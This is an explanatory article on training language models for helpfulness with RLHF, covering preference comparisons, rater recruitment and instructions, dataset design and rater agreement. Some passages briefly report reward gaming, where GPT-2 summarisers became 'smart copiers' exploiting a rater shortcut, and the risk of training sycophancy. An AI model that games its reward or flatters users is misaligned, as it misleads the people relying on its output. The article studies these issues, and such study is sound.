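# Training language models to be helpful from human preference comparisons, and how it differs from training for harmlessness

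## What helpfulness training sets out to do

Helpfulness training turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that does what people ask. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, usually paid workers, read two responses to the same prompt and choose the more helpful one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the preference model. Developers use a related method to train assistants to avoid harm, but with different prompts, different instructions to raters and a different standard for a good response.

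### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model starts with pretraining. Its developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behaviour) so that it predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out. For a text made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, it is

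$$P(\text{text}) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

The program writes text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability $P(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The model is called a policy when viewed as a rule for producing responses, and further training changes those probabilities.

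Pretraining does not favour responses that answer the user's request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do the task a user has in mind. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess at how a web page containing the original request might continue. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth, as Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported.

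A base model, which has only been pretrained, may well hold the information a user wants. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture from researcher Nathan Lambert's textbook project, the RLHF Book, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other later training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

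A good prompt can make a base model somewhat helpful. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's message. Large models then mostly responded as that assistant would. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, doubted that prompting could achieve much more, because a prompted model may only imitate a blend of its training text. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight because the assistants in that text could.

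Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of data. OpenAI's fine-tuning of InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and OpenAI described the result as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Even so, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

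### Helpful, honest and harmless

In 2021, Askell and colleagues defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. This definition has shaped much of the later work.

The researchers want a helpful assistant to do more than follow instructions. It should make a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as long as this isn't harmful, and be as concise and efficient as possible. It should ask follow-up questions when it needs more information, and respond with appropriate sensitivity, insight and discretion. Ideally, it also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, a user who asks how to build a website in assembly language, which spells out individual processor instructions, probably needs a different approach. In an appendix, the researchers describe the aim more broadly, as always trying to do what is in the humans' best interests.

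"Honest" means giving accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. An honest assistant also describes its own knowledge and abilities accurately, rather than just imitating a humble expert. "Harmless" means avoiding offensive or discriminatory output, politely refusing to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, recognising disguised requests for such aid, and taking care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues accepted that all three criteria are partly subjective and that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures. They wrote that whoever deploys an assistant has to take responsibility for how the criteria are defined.

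They also saw that they could combine helpfulness and harmlessness into a single criterion, since being harmed is never in people's interest and a withheld benefit can count as a harm. They kept the two separate because active harm and a missing benefit are easier to tell apart in practice. The two aims can conflict when one person wants help hurting another.

The teams that trained the first general assistants used a looser definition of helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues took it to mean following instructions and inferring what the user intended, and used raters' preferences as their main measure. They warned that the raters had not written the prompts and could misread the user's intent. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely left raters to interpret "helpful" for themselves. They argued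 that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. The drawback is that training encourages behavior such as redirecting a bad request only as far as raters reward it when they see it.

### Why raters choose instead of writing or marking

The most direct way to teach a model to respond well is to train it to imitate good responses written by people, and developers often do this as a first step. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes weaknesses in this approach. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the human examples, including the poor ones.

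Judging is also easier than writing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. For example, anyone can say which of two attempts by a simulated one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even though they couldn't easily show the robot how to do one. The gap is narrower for language, since most people can write an email. Even so, Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists as one of the core intuitions for why the data works so well that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

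Raters could also score each response separately, say out of ten, but this requires a shared scale. One rater may give a seven where another would give a five, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently with absolute numbers, while tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as those numbers.

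The best direct evidence on this point comes from outside language modelling. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons to see which group did better. Direct comparison was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, workers who compared directly had an error rate of 17%, against 46% for those who gave numbers, and a median time of 84 seconds, against 305.

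Comparisons had less of an advantage over scores in matters of taste. When workers judged advertising taglines, which have no correct answer, the rate of disagreement was 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores. Judging an assistant's responses is probably closer to this than to estimating distances, so the main reasons to use comparisons in helpfulness training are speed and the lack of a shared scale among raters, rather than a large gain in accuracy. A comparison also carries little information, because it records which response was preferred but not by how much. As Lambert notes, the preferred response may itself be wrong if all the available responses were.

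### Where rankings beat imitation

Askell and colleagues tested when learning from comparisons works better than imitation. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on pairs of a better and a worse text. Imitation models learned to reproduce the better text, while preference models learned to score it higher than the worse one. The researchers then measured how well each kind of model could pick out the better text in new examples. For the imitation models, they used the probability the model assigned to a text as its score.

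The answer depended on the task. The preference models did much better on the three datasets with graded quality, which covered summaries that people had ranked, the most sensible continuation of a described event, and which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. Their lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally on the six pass/fail datasets, which included whether Python code passes its tests, whether a model can supply the missing last word of a passage, and whether an action is morally acceptable.

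The researchers' explanation is that when quality is graded, a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the few best examples or learn to copy many mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from the whole range, because a mediocre text is still informative when compared with a worse one. Helpfulness is graded in this sense, since most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer but many that are better or worse.

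The boundary between yes-or-no tasks and graded ones is less clear than the result suggests. As Askell and colleagues observed, code either passes its tests or fails them, but its quality is a continuum. Their code models had also been trained on a great deal of Python before the experiment, which made imitation unusually strong. Earlier work on mathematics problems, with far less data, had found a benefit from training models to judge solutions.

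The experiment measured only judging, but an assistant also has to write. Stiennon and colleagues had already found evidence that training on comparisons can make a model's summaries better than the human-written ones it first learned from. Raters preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on comparisons, to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred summaries from the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model, also trained on comparisons, to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

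A preference model cannot contain more information than the comparisons it is trained on, so it is not obvious why training one first should work better than training the policy on the comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined several explanations and found most support for one based on the difference in difficulty between judging responses and writing them. When judging is simpler, a model can learn it from the comparisons relatively easily, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well according to some such simple judge.

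### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types, "My heating has been broken for a week. Can you write a message to my landlord?" The model produces two responses. One is a short, polite message that names the fault, says when it began and asks for a repair date. The other is four paragraphs on the duties of landlords, with no message. A rater picks the first. The record of this comparison includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but need not include the rater's reasons.

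The preference model usually starts as a copy of a language model, modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next token. Training on the comparison raises the message's score relative to the essay's. One comparison changes the model very little, but after tens of thousands, covering a wide range of requests, it can score responses that no rater has seen, such as a complaint about a lost parcel or a note to a child's school.

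Next, the policy writes a response to a new prompt, and the preference model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more probable, while a penalty discourages large departures from the starting policy. No human takes part in this loop. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Developers can then show raters pairs of responses from the improved policy and repeat the process.

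Ouyang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues skipped this stage and considered only feedback collection, the preference model and reinforcement learning essential. In both versions, the policy learns from predictions of raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for the user's best interests.

### From simulated robots to general assistants

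Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern deep learning in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Raters compared clips one to two seconds long, and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the language model GPT-2. They changed the style of its writing with 5,000 comparisons, but the summarisers they trained on 60,000 became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries with larger models and closer supervision of raters. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained a general assistant, InstructGPT, on the mixed requests of OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred its largest version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.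 That year Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also trained a conversational assistant for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a broader set of post-training techniques that has grown up around RLHF. Human comparisons are now one part of that set, and developers combine them with comparisons made by AI and automatic checks of correctness. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not publicly known.

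## Collecting comparisons from human raters

A preference model learns to reward different things depending on who the raters were, what instructions they had and which responses they saw. The teams that built the early assistants made different decisions on all three.

### A rater's conversation

In the helpfulness task that Bai and colleagues designed at Anthropic, a rater chats with the model and asks for help with anything that involves only text. The model gives two responses, A and B, and the rater picks the more helpful and honest one using eight buttons that range from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The conversation continues from the chosen response, and the rater writes a follow-up and chooses again. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

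The researchers largely let raters decide what "helpful" means, but gave them written advice with worked examples. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. The researchers told raters never to reward a response that quotes exactly $317, because the model can't look up prices and doesn't know the user's dates. A response that says the model can't search the internet and so can't help is good. A better one admits that it can't search, recommends a search engine and adds that such tickets generally cost a few hundred dollars. The researchers also wanted responses to show empathy to people in difficult personal situations and to answer practical questions concisely.

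Raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though the researchers had warned them about invented facts, websites and statistics. The researchers considered such links among the easiest falsehoods to catch. The helpfulness data also includes a little harmlessness training, because the researchers told raters that a good assistant politely refuses highly inappropriate requests.

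### Anthropic's raters and its three batches

Bai and colleagues found most of their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for a fixed payment each. They used workers in the United States with its "Masters" qualification, after spot-checking the wider pool and finding considerably lower quality. About 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They did not select raters on how well they chose between responses. They also hired freelancers through Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage good conversations, but the Mechanical Turk workers were faster and still supplied about 80% of the data.

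The researchers assumed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well. The evidence for this is thin. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, the best reviewers were not reliably the people whose own conversations had impressed the researchers. A more common check is to compare raters' choices with agreed answers, but this suits open-ended conversations poorly, because raters who raised difficult topics faced harder choices and so got lower agreement scores.

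A small and fairly uniform group of raters produced much of the data. Of the 28 regular raters who answered a survey, 23 were between 25 and 44, and 20 had a degree.

The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in three batches. The responses in the first 44,000 came from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if it had just read the sample conversations of Askell and colleagues. For the next 52,000, this model wrote several candidates, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the first batch selected the best. The last 22,000 came from models trained with RLHF, and the researchers replaced these models about once a week for five weeks. In this batch, some raters could also edit a response, and the edited version counted as preferred to the original. The group of raters changed during the project and probably improved, so differences between the batches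 may be partly due to the raters.

### Judging other people's requests

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues mostly separated the writing of prompts from the judging of responses. About 80% of the 33,000 prompts in the comparison data came from OpenAI's customers, and raters wrote the rest. A rater saw one prompt with between four and nine responses and ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses settles the order of every pair among them, which gives

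$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. One prompt therefore yielded between 6 and 36.

This method produces comparisons quickly and uses real customer requests, but raters had to guess the intent behind them. For example, a customer might enter two stories about frogs and expect the model to write a third. Raters skipped prompts where the task was very unclear, and they marked about 8% of the prompts in the training data as ambiguous.

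OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Unlike Anthropic, it tested their judgment before they started. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. Such screening favours people who already think like the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than human values in general.

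When these raters produced training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The excerpts that Ouyang and colleagues printed come from the evaluation instructions, so they do not show the standard that InstructGPT's preference model learned. They include a well-known test for borderline cases, in which raters choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

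Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. Its raters made over 1.4 million, covering safety as well as helpfulness. They wrote their own prompts, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and graded the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 to 249,000. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. As the models improved, raters graded a growing share of pairs "negligibly better or unsure" because they were choosing between two good responses.

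### A recent open dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses. The companies Scale AI and Translated recruited more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and asked for qualifications that matched the subject.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of prompts | Recruited by | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | None |
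| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | Relevant degree |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | Fluency in the language |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with text from other models. Two models from a pool of 17 then each wrote a response to the user's last message. Replacing the replies can make a conversation unnatural, because the user was responding to ChatGPT's original replies. The researchers looked at about a hundred conversations and found this was rare.

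Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They first scored both responses from one to five on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then chose one as slightly better, better or much better, or said that neither was valid, and gave a short reason. They were allowed to check facts with a search engine but not to use language models.

The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity usually matter only as tie-breakers. Raters should weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets only the team wrong.

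The researchers then removed any pair for which at least one rater had marked both responses as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments closest to one another on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If these three were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair. Otherwise, they averaged them and rounded the result. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the published dataset but did not train preference models on them.

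Filtering of this kind can remove a lot of data. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) dropped 10% of tasks because the raters' judgments were too far apart, then left out 22% of the rest because the judgments averaged about zero. This made the raters appear to agree much more closely. Some of the discarded judgments were probably careless, but others must have reflected real differences in what people find helpful, and a preference model trained on the remaining pairs learns little about those differences.

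Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference also set aside whole categories of request, including medical, legal and financial advice and anything that asked for unsafe content, even if it was for a novel. People often ask assistants for advice on health and money, so a developer who used this dataset would need other data to cover those requests.

### What is public about current practice

Lambert describes collecting human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent collections of human preferences that a developer has released for its models. Many new teams use AI feedback or preference models trained by others instead of collecting human preferences themselves.

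In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, either directly or through data companies. Outsiders know much less about what these companies tell their raters, such as how to weigh a brief answer against a thorough one. According to Lambert, the AI company and the data company agree on detailed documents that cover priorities and unusual cases, but the published example he gives, OpenAI's for InstructGPT, dates from 2022.

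### How the design of the task affects what a model learns

Raters who can declare a tie may do so to avoid a hard choice. Wang and colleagues therefore left the option out of HelpSteer2-Preference, hoping that raters would look more closely for small differences. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

In the remaining cases a forced choice may be little better than a guess. Bai and colleagues told undecided raters to press a button near the middle, then discarded all comparisons with the weakest grade of preference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA instead told raters who saw a tie to rate the shorter response slightly better. Some of the preference for brevity in that dataset therefore comes from this instruction, and a preference model cannot separate it from the raters' own taste.

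**Strength of preference.** Raters can say how much better one response is than the other, but developers don't always use this information. Bai and colleagues gave equal weight to every comparison they kept. Meta trained its preference model to score two responses further apart when the rater's preference was stronger, which raised accuracy on its helpfulness data only from 62.5% to about 63%.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training preference models on HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a preference model gives the better response the higher score. A model trained without using how strongly raters preferred one response scored 91.5, as did one trained with Meta's method. Giving "much better" comparisons three times the weight of "slightly better" ones raised the score to 92.7.

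Grades of preference strength may also mean different things to different groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters most often judged one response "better", while the judgments of Translated's raters most often averaged to a tie. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses were closer in quality. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also recruited the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the most common result was a tie, and the code prompts produced firm judgments even though they came from the same collection as the multilingual ones.

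**Written instructions.** Raters tend to explain their preferences using criteria mentioned in the developers' guidelines. For code, NVIDIA asked raters to check whether a response included enough explanatory comments. Raters mentioned length or detail in 38% of code comparisons, compared with 31% across the whole dataset, and the researchers think this instruction probably caused the difference. It could also come from the nature of code tasks, since code responses were longer than the others.

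Comparisons collected over multi-turn conversations, rather than single requests, can teach a model to handle follow-up questions and corrections. But in Anthropic's data, each conversation continued from the response the rater preferred, so there are fewer examples of recovering from a bad reply.

Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the related question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. The writer knows what they wanted but may favour a response that agrees with them, which would encourage sycophancy. Using a second person makes live conversations impractical, because the conversation can't continue until that person chooses a response. NVIDIA avoided this delay by using past conversations, but its raters, like OpenAI's, had to work out what someone else had meant.

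A preference model learns only about the kinds of response in its comparisons. Bai and colleagues found an example when they tested their preference models on human-written text. One question was how US presidential elections work. In one response the writer admitted not knowing, and in the other the writer gave a confident but subtly wrong explanation. The preference models strongly favoured the wrong explanation. The researchers suspected this was because the training data contained only text from language models.

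Lambert advises collecting comparisons of responses from the model in training, or from close relatives, because each model has its own writing style. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models, which makes the data varied, but the dataset fits this advice less well as it ages. The researchers chose models that were popular in August 2024, and a developer in 2026 would be training a model quite unlike any of them.

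### Teaching raters how to choose

Another approach is to change how raters express their preferences. An RLHF algorithm has to assume a rule for how people turn what they value into choices. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm will misjudge what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can influence people to follow the assumed rule. The "preference models" in the title are these rules, not models that score responses.

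The participants compared pairs of short drives by a vehicle on a grid. Each move cost one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the destination earned 50. The researchers taught everyone this scoring system, and then tried to steer their choices towards one of two rules:

- **Points:** prefer the drive that collects more points.
- **Decisions:** prefer the drive that loses less compared with the best possible moves.

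The rules can conflict. For example, one vehicle might pick up a nearby coin and end up no closer to its destination, while the other heads straight there but doesn't arrive before the clip ends.

Showing people the relevant number for each drive moved their choices significantly towards the intended rule, with about 40 people in each group. Real raters couldn't be given these numbers, because calculating them requires already knowing what the rater values. Teaching people to work out the numbers themselves also had a significant effect for both rules, with ten people in each group. When other participants learned a rule in one game and then made choices in a different one, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the decisions rule took so much effort to learn that people were tired by the second game.

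Rewording the question had a weaker effect. Nine people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices that fitted the points rule slightly better than those of nine people asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random events, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction.

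The steering was meant to help an algorithm work out the scoring system from people's choices. In most of the experiments, steered choices led to better results than unsteered ones. The clearest exception was the group that learned the points rule and used it in the same game. Their choices matched the rule closely, but the algorithm learned less from them than from the choices of untrained people.

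These were small experiments, and comparing drives is quite different from comparing an assistant's responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between such rules largely disappear when raters judge single responses, as they usually do for language models. They expect their methods to be more useful for models that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

In the game, the researchers had set the scoring system themselves, so they could check whether steering people's choices made those choices a better guide to it. Developers can't check this when raters judge a message to a landlord, because they are trying to learn the raters' own opinions. If training makes raters more consistent here, the raters may be expressing their own preferences more clearly, or they may just be repeating the developer's.

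## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Developers usually have no correct answers to check helpfulness ratings against, so they compare raters' choices with other people's. Two raters typically agree on which of two responses is more helpful 70% to 77% of the time. If they picked at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

### What the published figures compare

The best-known figures on rater agreement come from early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic. Later ones come from *RMB* (2024), a student-labelled test set for preference models, and from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for which 16 experts compared AI-written research reports.

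| People compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters, with each other | Assistant responses | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT's held-out raters, with each other | Assistant responses | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers, with its crowdworkers | Assistant responses, for helpfulness and harm | About 63% |
| Raters for Stiennon and colleagues, with each other | Summaries | 72% |
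| *RMB*'s students, with each other | Helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB*'s students, with each other | Harmlessness | 86% |
| The 16 experts, with each other | Research reports | 71.4% |

Later papers sometimes misread Anthropic's figure as the agreement rate among its annotators, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. The figure is how often Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on about 320 test examples. Two crowdworkers could agree more often than that if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference models were several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

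InstructGPT's held-out raters produced none of the training data. They came from the same companies as the training raters but did not take OpenAI's screening test. They still agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, so the screening does not explain the agreement. However, the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

How often raters agree depends heavily on how hard the comparison is. Researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which paired a weaker model's summary with a human-written one. After discussing the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time. A project can therefore report higher agreement simply because its pairs are easier.

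Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs, and either group could call a pair equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called the pair equal and the other preferred one response.

Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $C$ is the agreement expected by chance,

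$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at complete agreement. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. Kappa was highest for law and regulation, at 0.50, and lowest for the arts, at 0.35. Raters seem to agree more easily when they can check more of the content.

### Asking the same person twice

A retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that firm differences of opinion only partly explain why raters disagree. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without.

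Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. But they were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted, and the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially.

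### The noise ceiling

If raters disagree, even a perfect preference model can't predict every choice. This limit on its accuracy is the noise ceiling.

Suppose that each pair has a majority answer, the one most raters would choose, and that each rater independently gives it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both give the majority answer or both give the other one:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

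Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

For InstructGPT's training raters, $A$ is 0.726, so $p$ is about 0.84. A model that always predicted the majority answer would match a single rater's label about 84% of the time. The other 16% would count as errors, even though the model predicted the majority answer correctly.

The calculation assumes that raters choose between two options without ties, judge independently and are equally reliable, and that all pairs are equally hard. The results from Stiennon's team show that the last assumption is false, and relaxing it lowers the ceiling. At the extreme, raters might all agree on 45.2% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters would then agree 72.6% of the time, because their random choices would match half the time. A perfect predictor would also match a single rater's label only 72.6% of the time. With pairs of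 varying difficulty, the ceiling for InstructGPT's raters is therefore between about 73% and 84%.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Its own model reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% is the lowest possible upper bound under these assumptions. If all pairs were equally hard, the upper bound would be about 83%, leaving much more room for improvement.

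Testing against a majority vote instead of a single label also raises the highest accuracy a model can reach. If each rater independently gives the majority answer 84% of the time, the majority vote of three raters matches it about 93% of the time.

A preference model can average out individual raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues' largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

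The same formula suggests that if people repeat a choice 68% of the time, as in the retest, each choice matches the person's own usual answer roughly 80% of the time. Even a preference model built for one person would therefore fail to predict many of that person's choices. These calculations can't detect biases that raters share, because raters with the same bias agree with each other.

### Why raters disagree

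*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on why raters disagree, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the rater. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. When raters judge helpfulness, carelessness causes mostly random disagreement, while different tastes and different understandings of "helpful" cause systematic disagreement.

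Careless raters misread a request or miss an error. More labels or better checks can reduce the effect of these mistakes, but carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. The researchers on Stiennon's team had every reason to be careful, yet they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The team also found that removing workers with low agreement rates did not improve its preference model. Including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out, so those labels evidently contained some information about which summary was better.

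Careful raters can also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A retest would not reveal this difference, because each person could apply their own meaning consistently. Researchers would have to ask raters how they understood the word, or look for patterns in how different groups answer.

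Clearer criteria may help raters agree. In an experiment reported in *DMoERM* (2024), three raters compared responses to writing tasks. They gave only an overall preference for one set of pairs, but for another they first scored how well each response matched the user's intent, along with its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic. They agreed more on these criteria than on a direct overall choice, and their final preferences also agreed more often when they had scored the criteria first. The experiment used only 200 pairs, and the higher agreement might partly mean that raters had adopted the researchers' idea of good writing. Raters must also still decide how much weight to give each criterion. *RMB*'s students chose the five features they considered most important from a list of key features for each request, yet they agreed on helpfulness only 70% of the time.

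Raters who understand the task in the same way still differ in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per pair of responses. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters chose different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Raters' different preferences about length and detail were a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two responses to a question about gold and silver necklaces as gifts were 356 and 53 words long, and neither length was wrong. Unclear requests were a likely cause in 20% and 22% of the samples, respectively, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

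Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. But they left out pairs where every preference was slight, which are the most likely to involve guesswork. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text instead of asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another about them. The study is good evidence that many strong disagreements are reasonable, but it doesn't show what share of all disagreement is reasonable.

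### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether each label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

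In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently depending on whether they are told of a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Developers can learn something about what a person values from a constructed preference, but the preference may change with the wording or context.

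Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from language models, and found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same.

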